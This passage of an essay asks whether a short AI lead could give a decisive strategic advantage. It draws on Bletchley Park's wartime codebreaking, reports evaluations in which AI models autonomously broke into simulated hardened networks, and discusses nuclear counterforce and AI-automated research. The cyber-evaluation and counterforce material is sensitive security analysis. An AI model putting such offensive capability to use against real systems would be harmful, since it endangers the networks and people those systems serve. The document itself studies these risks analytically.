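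Everyone on a radio network used the same key, so once Bletchley had solved one message it could read all the others until the key changed. Harry Hinsley, a historian who worked at Bletchley during the war, recalled in a talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993), that at one time the Germans ran about fifty networks, each with its own key. He said Bletchley usually had the most urgent keys by breakfast.

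The German navy's keys were harder to find, because its operators chose from eight rotors and made fewer mistakes. Bletchley read naval messages regularly only after British sailors captured documents from German vessels in the spring of 1941. In February 1942 the U-boat command added a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read the U-boats' messages for ten months. It began reading them again in December with the help of codebooks that sailors had taken from a sinking U-boat.

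German headquarters in Berlin used a different, more complex machine to write to senior generals. Codebreakers first read some of these messages by hand. Post Office engineers then built Colossus, an electronic computer that started work at Bletchley early in 1944.

### Steering around the U-boats

Information from Bletchley could be useful within hours. At 10:40 on 12 October 1941, Bletchley warned the Admiralty that four U-boats threatened SC48, a convoy on its way from Nova Scotia to Liverpool. The Admiralty alerted Washington half an hour later, and by 13:15 the convoy had orders to change course. Three days later the convoy met another U-boat by chance and lost three ships. Bletchley had decrypted the instructions to the U-boats in that area 26 hours too late.

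Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the enemy's most important ciphers. Hinsley (1992) compares shipping losses before and after the British broke the German naval cipher. U-boats sank 282,000 tons a month in the four months to the end of June 1941 and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. He cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The fall in sinkings accounts for slightly less than a million tons of that. The rest is the additional tonnage that a growing U-boat fleet would presumably have sunk without Ultra.

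The fleet was growing. A US Navy history, *Start of Wolf Packs*, puts the average number of U-boats at sea in the Atlantic at about 18 in April 1941 and 36 in August. But it notes a shortage of experienced commanders, so the extra boats would probably have sunk fewer ships each. Germany also moved 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean in those months. Hinsley credits this move to Ultra too, because Ultra had helped the British sink so many supply ships there, but that was separate from steering convoys. Oehlen's plot of monthly sinkings shows little change around the first break, perhaps because the Allies were still learning to use the intelligence. The figure of 350 ships is therefore shaky.

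Sinkings rose two- to threefold during the ten months without decrypts in 1942. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives monthly totals of 129, 136 and 117 for that summer. But the United States had just entered the war, and U-boats were finding unescorted ships along its coast. Many of those ships would have sunk even if Bletchley had been reading every message, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the missing decrypts.

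Oehlen found better evidence by comparing individual U-boats. He collected 43,272 decrypted messages from December 1942 to the end of the war and identified the days on which the Allies learned a U-boat's position. For at least five days afterwards, that boat sank merchant ships at a rate about 80% lower than expected from other boats on patrol. The result held when he left out messages that mentioned convoys, which a captain might have sent just before or after an attack. From this he estimates that decrypts prevented the loss of 421 ships, or 40% of the losses that would otherwise have occurred, and saved about 6,700 sailors. Replacing the ships would have cost about $16 billion in today's money, compared with about $1.1 billion for breaking Enigma.

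He also compared odd-numbered and even-numbered days. The German navy changed part of its Enigma settings only on odd-numbered days, so Bletchley found the key about eight hours faster on even-numbered days. U-boats hit 23% fewer ships on those days. This test is weaker than it looks, because the gap between odd and even days was about as large, in ships per day, when Bletchley could not read the messages at all. Losses were much higher then, so that gap was only 6% of the total and could easily have been chance.

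Convoys could also avoid U-boats only while parts of the ocean were free of them. By March 1943 Germany had about 70 boats in the North Atlantic, too many to avoid, and that month they sank 48 ships there. In May they sank only 19 ships and lost 34 boats. By then the Allies had added escorts, aircraft carriers, long-range aircraft and better radar. Hinsley thinks Ultra made these forces far more effective but could not have won the battle without them.

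### Rommel's fuel and the Normandy beaches

In the summer of 1941 Bletchley also broke the Italian machine cipher for messages about ships supplying General Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa. Around the time of the British offensive that November, the share of these ships that the British sank rose from 20% to 50%. In the second half of August 1942 the British destroyed a third of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41% of the fuel, and he soon had to abandon an attack after two days. General Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, believed that without Ultra Rommel would have reached Cairo that summer.

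Early in 1942, though, the same decrypts were of very little use. German aircraft had neutralised Malta, the island from which the British attacked the supply ships, so knowing when a ship would sail no longer helped them sink it. At the Battle of El Alamein that October, the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as Rommel. Hinsley thinks this mattered more than Ultra, and finds it remarkable that the British let Rommel's army escape despite a steady supply of decrypts.

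Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, Bletchley read the messages of the German secret service, which let the British catch its spies as they arrived in Britain, make some of them send false reports, and check whether Germany believed the reports. *Sulla decifratura di Enigma* (2020) credits Ultra with confirming that the Germans expected a landing at Calais. Hinsley describes a less complete success, because decrypts in May showed the Germans worrying about Normandy and sending troops there. Those decrypts came early enough for the Allies to change their plans for one of the beaches.

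The Allies knew the number, identity and location of the 58 German divisions in the west almost perfectly. They did not know the exact position of a tank division near Caen, and Hinsley blames this gap for their failure to take the city in the first two days. On the morning of 10 June, decrypts revealed the location of the headquarters planning the main German counter-attack. Allied aircraft destroyed the headquarters the same day.

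### How much shorter was the war?

In 1993 Hinsley estimated that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He reasoned that without it, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942 and the British would have lost Malta as well, so the Allies could not have cleared North Africa until at least the summer of 1944. If they had given up on the Mediterranean and prepared to invade France instead, U-boats would have sunk too many of the ships they needed. Either way, he thought, the invasion would have had to wait until about 1946. By then the Germans would have finished their coastal defences and had jet aircraft and much better U-boats.

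This reasoning is more reliable for estimating when the Allies would have invaded France than when the war would have ended. Hinsley declined to say what would have happened on the eastern front, where the Soviet army might have defeated Germany before any landing in France. Asked about the atomic bomb, he agreed that the Allies might well have used it on Germany, but he left it out of his estimate as too speculative. The United States had its first bombs about three months after Germany surrendered. If atomic bombs or the Soviet army would have ended the war in late 1945 without Ultra, then Ultra shortened it by months rather than years.

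Hinsley gave lower figures at other times. According to the British Academy's memoir of him, he thought the war might have lasted two years longer without the intelligence effort, and "certainly one". Without Ultra, the Allies would have adapted, for example by moving long-range aircraft to the Atlantic sooner, which makes the lower end of his range more plausible.

Other historians think Ultra's effects have been exaggerated. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, says in the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that Bletchley was not the war winner many Britons think it was. He told CNN, in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline, that "intelligence never wins a war on its own" because force is also necessary. Bell (2001), reviewing W. J. R. Gardner's *Decoding History*, writes that historians often inflated Ultra's importance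 after the secret came out in 1974. Gardner himself, according to *Derek Law's Bibliography*, thinks Ultra was useful in the Atlantic but only "very occasionally crucial".

Hinsley would have accepted much of this. He thought the Allies would have won without Ultra, because the Soviet Union survived the German invasion and the United States joined the war. Ultra therefore made Allied forces more effective, but it was not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. It could decide a campaign between closely matched forces, as it probably did in Egypt in the summer of 1942.

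### Why it paid off so fast

Four conditions let Bletchley's work affect the war within days or weeks. The table pairs each one with a case where it was missing.

| Condition | How Bletchley met it | A case without it |
|---|---|---|
| One success opens many others | Everyone on a network shared a key | Bletchley could not read the Italian forces' new codebooks after 1940, although they were less modern than Enigma |
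| Existing forces can act on the information | Convoys could turn, and aircraft and submarines were already hunting supply ships | Malta in early 1942 |
| A central body gets it to the right people in time | One codebreaking centre sent U-boat positions to one Admiralty office | In Norway in 1940 the British had many decrypts but no secure way to use them |
| The enemy keeps using the same system | German investigators kept concluding that Enigma was safe | The fourth rotor in 1942 |

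The Allies gave up some of the benefit of codebreaking to keep the enemy from noticing it. In the Mediterranean, the British did not attack supply ships they had learned about from Ultra until an aircraft or submarine had visibly found them. Hinsley recalled that the Germans and Italians therefore thought the British had 400 submarines when they had 25. In the Atlantic, the Allies sank only about one extra U-boat for every ninety positions they decrypted. Oehlen thinks they often held back on purpose, since nearly all the added danger fell on the most successful commanders. Some information also came too late, and some attacks failed.

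### Clerks, radios and commanders

Bletchley needed complementary investment too. Its staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944. Roughly three-quarters were women, many of whom ran the machines or kept the records. Garrett-Harsch, reviewing Ferris's history *Behind the Enigma*, mentions struggles between government departments and the difficulty of managing brilliant, independent analysts.

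In October 1941 Turing and three colleagues wrote directly to Churchill because they could not get enough staff through the usual channels. They told him that the shortage delayed finding the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day, and that about twenty untrained clerks would solve the problem. Churchill ordered his staff to give them all they wanted "on extreme priority".

As with computers, the length of the wait depends on the starting date. Bletchley began reading naval Enigma regularly more than eight years after the first Polish break, but less than two years after the Polish handover. From either date, most of the wait was spent learning to break the ciphers. Once Bletchley could read the U-boats' messages, the Admiralty could use them immediately. A brilliant invention does need an organisation around it, as the lag argument holds, but an organisation of 7,000 people can change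 much faster than an economy.

Commanders still had to be able to use what they learned. Before German paratroopers attacked Crete in May 1941, the British knew everything about the plan except the date and the balance between airborne and seaborne troops, according to NZHistory. They lost the island anyway. Richter's *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete* points out that the defenders had far more men and heavy weapons than the attackers, so a lack of force may not fully explain the defeat, though they had almost no air cover and were short of radios and transport.

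On the first night, the commander of the battalion guarding the airfield at Maleme lost contact with some of his companies and withdrew. The Germans then used the airfield to bring in reinforcements. Good information could not make up for missing radios, but it did help the defenders inflict such heavy losses that Hitler never ordered another airborne attack on that scale.

### The Germans were reading too

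For part of the war, each side read the other's messages. German codebreakers read the cipher that the British and American navies used for convoys, and in the first half of 1942 they also read reports from the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped Rommel. *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (Behrens, 1954) used the U-boat command's captured war diary to measure the effect on North Atlantic convoys. Behrens found that U-boats were about twice as good at finding a convoy when the diary mentioned decrypted messages about it, and estimated that the Allies lost more than 60 ships as a result between July 1942 and March 1944.

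Behrens calculated how many convoys the U-boats would have found if each had searched 1,900 square miles a day, their average against convoys for which the diary mentions no decrypts. In late 1942, when German codebreakers were having little success, each U-boat searched about 2,500 square miles a day. If the calculation uses that rate instead, it shows no extra losses. But convoys were then keeping to the same route for months, which made them easier to find, so the true number of extra losses is probably between zero and 60 ships.

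Hinsley says that the Germans lost access to the convoy cipher at the end of 1942, but the diary shows that they used it best in early 1943, until the Allies changed the cipher that June. The messages included Allied estimates of U-boat positions. A more suspicious reader might have worked out from these that Enigma was no longer safe.

### Eight months of reading the U-boats

Bletchley's first run of success against the U-boats lasted about eight months, from June 1941 to the end of January 1942, which is close to the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese AI models. The codebreaking may have saved hundreds of ships in that time, but the U-boat fleet survived and sank far more ships in 1942. Ultra was worth much more over the whole war because the British regained their lead and then kept it until Germany surrendered. Germany never caught up, partly because it did not know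 that its ciphers had been broken.

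## Cyber attack, intelligence and the nuclear deterrent as shortcuts

A military hacking unit or an intelligence agency could start using a new tool long before the rest of its country had reorganised around it, as Bletchley Park did. People who expect a short AI lead to be decisive often have such an organisation in mind. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) calls their usual proposals "wonder-weapons". They include a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy, surveillance that can find every nuclear missile, and a machine that makes better decisions than human commanders.

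Weisiger, a political scientist, expects AGI to bring real military advantages but thinks people overstate them. Armies at war try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. In 1940, the Allies could have cut off the German army in France if their generals had understood its plan sooner. He argues that AI might have recommended the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. This argument is weaker when the victim doesn't know it is under attack, as when Germany didn't know the Allies had broken Enigma.

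### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 an Anthropic model became the first to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The table adds later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

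| Simulated network | Model | Reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

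The Last Ones has weak defences and a route that its designers built in for the attacker to find, while Zero Energy has much stronger defences and no planned route. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

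These results strengthen the case that a short lead could be decisive. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model seven months ahead could reliably complete tasks almost three times as long. The gap can be much larger on a single task, as with Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never completed and its successor always did.

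In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the company's highest cyber rating, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

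Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also concludes that the model could put real systems at risk but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets of tests used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning, so both findings may be correct.

Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be. No security staff were watching it, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a standard Windows protection was off. A configuration mistake also let the models start with more access than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, says the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief as saying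 it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

### Why breaking in is not the same as disarming

Unlike a criminal, who can make money from any weak network, a state that wants to disarm its rival has to get into particular networks, such as those that control air defences, and keep them disabled long enough for its forces to benefit.

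Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, shows how much work it can take to attack one such target. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel built it. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010, but its output of enriched uranium rose that year. The attackers had reportedly spent years on the project and rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. AI could have helped them write the software faster, but they would still have had to obtain centrifuges for the rehearsals.

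Natanz had no direct connection to the internet, a precaution known as an air gap. Weisiger argues that even AGI could not reliably cross one. Stuxnet did cross the gap at Natanz, probably with human help, so air gaps are a better defence against software acting alone than against a state with spies.

Russia has attacked Ukrainian networks for more than a decade. In December 2015 its hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within about six hours. An hour before the invasion of February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Ukrainian army used some of the modems but kept fighting. In December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, for several days. Russia used missiles and drones to try to black out whole cities in the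 autumn of 2022, and the damage took far longer to repair.

Weisiger points out that Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons in Ukraine, yet never disabled Ukrainian society as a whole. But Russia depended on a limited number of skilled hackers, and Ukrainian engineers could usually concentrate on one emergency at a time. At $168 a run, a country with much better models could attack thousands of networks at once, which no defender has experienced.

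Even so, a thousand simultaneous attacks would need a thousand ways in, and some targets would require as much preparation as Natanz did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that an attacker would still have to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" any security team. A state that managed all this would also need troops ready to move, because the victim would start repairing its systems immediately.

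### How long a lead in hacking would last

Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download, so other governments can test how far these models are behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the leading two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attempt to attack a simulated network using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the American models that the Chinese ones matched, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so price would not stop a follower.

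The next gap could be longer. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026. A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber capability during 2027.

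AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes an initiative of more than $100 million that Anthropic launched alongside Mythos Preview to secure critical software. If defenders find a flaw first and everyone installs the patch, an attacker whose model finds the same flaw six months later cannot exploit it. The NCSC tells organisations to install such patches within hours, but many will not manage this.

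The repairs also protect the leader's rivals. When an American company fixes a flaw in software that Chinese offices use, American spies lose a way in. An intelligence agency could keep some flaws secret, but then its own country's companies would stay exposed to anyone else who found them. China is replacing foreign software in government offices with its own, which American companies have little reason to repair. Chinese defenders would have to check this software with weaker models, so it may be the part of China's defences most exposed to a lead of a few months.

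A country could use a seven-month lead in AI to break into many networks and remain there, unnoticed, after its rival had caught up. The rival could then use its own improved models to look for intruders. A government that expected such an attack could also disconnect its most important systems and practise working without them.

Some sceptics note that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber tests. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about criminals, but we can infer little from it about governments, which would normally save their best access to enemy networks for a war.

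### Faster analysis of the same photographs

Intelligence agencies collect far more photographs, intercepted calls and documents than their analysts can study. An AI system that could analyze them all would be valuable immediately, and a few hundred analysts could run it.

How much AI would help depends on the steps before and after the analysis. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher just as it arrives at a site, analysts need three hours to spot it, and an aircraft needs another hour to reach it. If the launcher moves every two hours, it always escapes. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the aircraft arrives after 61 minutes and can destroy it. Cutting the analysis further, to one second, would add nothing. And if the satellite passes over only twice a day, most launchers will come and go without appearing in any photograph. A country without the aircraft would only learn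 more accurately where the launchers are.

Bletchley Park's intelligence was likewise useful only because convoys could change course and aircraft could attack. The United States already has many satellites, agents and aircraft, so it can gain more from better analysis than a country with equally good AI but few of these assets.

The US-Israeli campaign against Iran is the clearest recent case. The Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the campaign, according to Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* credits AI-powered intelligence with much of the precision of the strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its commanders. It is hard to tell how much AI added, because Israel had long had agents inside Iran, had already damaged much of the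 country's air defence, and had killed senior commanders in earlier campaigns.

A rival could respond without building better AI by moving its launchers more often, setting out decoys and using its radios less. Each of these makes the rival's forces slower or harder to coordinate, which itself helps the leader. The leader's advantage would last longest if the rival didn't realise how much the leader could work out from the information it had, but public discussion of AI in the Iran strikes makes that unlikely.

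### Why almost all of the missiles is not enough

Hacking and better intelligence might help win a war against a country without nuclear weapons. Dominating a nuclear power is much harder, because it can threaten to destroy the attacker's cities even while it is losing.

Nuclear powers protect their threat of retaliation with second-strike forces, which are weapons that could survive a surprise attack. Some are on submarines that stay hidden at sea for months, and others are on trucks that move along roads and through forests. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969, so that an attack that destroyed every British base would still leave one submarine able to retaliate.

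An attacker therefore has to disable nearly everything at once. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance, p, of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who succeeded 99 times out of 100 would be more likely than not to face retaliation. Each surviving missile may carry several warheads, although missile defences might stop some. In October 1962 General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at most 90% of the known Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

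Real outcomes would not be independent. If one communications fault kept every crew from receiving orders, all 100 launchers could fail together, so an attack on command might look more promising than hunting launchers one by one. But if the attacker made one wrong assumption about how the launchers hide, dozens of them could survive.

### Could AI find the submarines?

Weisiger's case against a disarming strike depends on nuclear weapons being easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to reverse both. He suggests that better sensors and analysis could locate even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage nuclear forces on land, and missile defence could improve greatly.

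Part of this is plausible with existing equipment. AI could compare radar images, intercepted signals and underwater recordings far faster than people can, and notice habits that launcher crews do not know they have. American officers have used the phrase "left of launch" since at least 2014 for efforts to stop missiles before they are launched, and The New Republic argues that the kind of AI used against Iran is now spreading to such plans.

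AI can analyse only what a sensor records, however. Radio waves and light travel poorly through seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet. Brookings' *AI below the waterline*, published in September 2026, concludes that the laws of physics keep the seas "far from transparent" for now. A single detection also goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres after an hour, and within about 155,000 after a day, an area larger than England. The attacker would have to follow every boat continuously until the strike.

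Mobile launchers are easier to see but have still been very hard to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Coalition made roughly 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and related sites. The Coalition had a large technological lead, but the US Air Force's own survey afterwards could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Drones and radar satellites have improved greatly since then, so an attacker would probably do better today, but would have to destroy almost every launcher.

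New sensors and weapons would take years to build, even if AI designed them in a week. Shipyards would have to produce the underwater drones, and rockets would have to put the satellites in orbit. The Patriot missile took the United States 19 years. A country that worked five times as fast would still need almost four years, more than six times the average gap between American and Chinese AI models. The rival would probably notice hundreds of new drones following its submarines long before the system was ready.

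Engineers would then have to test the system. They could practise against their own country's submarines and run simulations, but a simulation can include only what they know about the rival's forces, and the rival keeps the important parts secret. A full rehearsal against the real targets would look like the start of a war, so the government would have to trust that the system would work almost perfectly on first use. A far more capable AI might shorten development, but its makers would still need a way to convince a president that the AI's estimate of how well the system would work was right.

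### Attacks on command, and what a rival could do

An attacker who disrupted command would not need to find every weapon, because a missile crew that receives no order may not fire. Software might cause some of that disruption. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, so its forces might depend more than other countries' forces on orders arriving early in a crisis.

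Governments have planned for this danger since the Cold War. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government no longer exists. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. An attacker that silenced a government might therefore trigger the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

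A rival could also build more weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to go from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If 1% survived an attack, China would have 6 warheads left today and 15 in 2035. Building warheads takes years too, but the rival only has to protect some of its force, while the attacker has to neutralize nearly all of it.

Automating retaliation would be quicker and more dangerous, since a false alarm could start a war that no leader had chosen. It could also make threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear strikes on any NATO country that helped it. Participants found the threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, and they were more likely to back down. People may act differently in a crisis than in a survey,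 but the result suggests that a country behind in AI could use fairly simple automation to offset part of the leading country's advantage.

In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That commitment would be hardest to keep if one government believed the other was about to find its submarines. Weisiger thinks military AI will destabilise relations between great powers only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. A leader who believed them might let a machine control nuclear retaliation years before anyone had a weapon that could disarm the country.

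## Whether AI research done by AI could stretch a short lead

An AI company that uses its own models to build better ones is a single organisation whose staff already use AI all day, and it owns the software it wants to improve. It doesn't have to get past anyone's defences or wait for hospitals and factories to change how they work. This makes AI research the most important of the narrow channels. If models made research much faster, a lead of a few months could amount to years of progress, and the leading country could then use the better models for hacking, intelligence and weapons design.

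The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic ran about 30,000 AI agents at a time on its main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Nobody knows how many human researchers it would take to do the work of 30,000 agents, but Anthropic could use them without waiting for other firms to adopt AI.

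### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a short lead could be decisive even if AI progress is gradual and many projects share in it. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

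He claims that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks Germany in 1939 could have beaten all the armies of 1910 combined. If technology changes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

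Kokotajlo explains how a project could get so far ahead by imagining laboratories that either publish each discovery or hoard it. Every laboratory can use the public discoveries and its own hoard, so the one with the largest hoard knows more than any other, even if the others together discover far more. He expected leaks to increase much less than the pace of research, since spies would still be people working their way into organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

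In Kokotajlo's sketch of the future, the leader is six months ahead at the critical time, which he says would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead is equivalent to 30 years only if progress is 60 times faster, and a four-month lead only if it is 90 times faster.

The claim about conquest is also doubtful, because armies depend on trade and supply chains. A German army sent back from 1939 to 1910 would probably have won its first battles, but it would then have needed fuel, spare parts and ammunition that the factories of 1910 could not supply in the necessary quantity or quality. A country that leads in AI has the same weakness if it buys its chips abroad. An army can also win battles without securing lasting control of a country. In 2001 the United States drove the Taliban government, which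 was armed largely with weapons from the 1980s, out of the Afghan capital within weeks, but the Taliban returned to power twenty years later.

Kokotajlo's historical examples are also great powers, so they offer little evidence about companies. Christiano doubted that a small team could outcompete everyone else, but he accepted that a major country might pull ahead and easily win a war, and that it might do so in less time as progress sped up.

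Kokotajlo later found a different mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he writes that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. By analogy, if two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays the same. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, the gap in time shrinks.

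The wind stands for public discoveries, which speed up every laboratory at once. Kokotajlo concluded that a leader who produces only a small part of the world's progress would find it very hard to stay three years ahead while everything sped up. He still thinks faster progress reduces the lead a country needs. He also thinks one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start.

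### A four-month lead at ten times the pace

Suppose AI at a certain level makes its owner's research ten times faster, and the leader reaches that level four months before its rival. The table shows progress from that level, in months of research at the old pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap in progress | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 months |
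| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 | 4 months |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4 months |
| 12 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 4 months |

By the time the rival reaches the starting level, the leader has made 40 months of progress. The rival then speeds up just as much, so the gap stays at that size. The rival always needs four months to reach the leader's present level, as it did before.

Forty months is about the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the models of summer 2026. That is a huge difference between two AI systems, though still far less than the Coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. If the leader's pace kept rising, the gap in progress would keep growing even if the gap in time stayed at four months.

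For the gap in time to grow, the rival must be slower than the leader was at the same level of capability:

extra time gap per month of progress = (1 ÷ rival's pace) − (1 ÷ leader's pace)

If the rival has fewer chips and its research runs only five times faster, it needs eight months to make the 40 months of progress that the leader made in four. The time gap between them then grows from four months to eight, and reaches 16 after 120 months of progress. The leader could create this difference in research speed by buying up chips, hiring the rival's best researchers or persuading governments to restrict the rival. A more capable model alone would not create it if the rival soon had an equally capable one.

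The gap in time shrinks if the rival speeds up before it has built an equally good model. Suppose both laboratories become ten times faster on the same day, because the discoveries behind the speedup are public. The leader is still ahead by what used to be four months of progress, but the rival can now make that progress in 12 days.

A company that sells its best model makes this second outcome more likely, because rival researchers can use the model to write their own code. To preserve the 40 months, the company would have to limit the model to its own staff and give up the sales.

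### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses an Epoch AI scale, explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any part of it. Anthropic calculated the figure from its internal records, so no outsider has checked it.

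If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. For research to be ten times as fast, the remaining work would have to take a tenth of the time that all the work originally took. The true gain could be higher than 1.35, because AI may also save time on work it only collaborates on, or lower, because supervising it takes time.

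Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into a textbook case. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. A chart from OpenAI's report, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows that the median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing per day in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the jump after July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find agents useful, or at least that OpenAI lets them spend freely, but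 it does not measure discoveries.

Employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive, whereas technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, an outside assessment of a section in an Anthropic risk report, mentions research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

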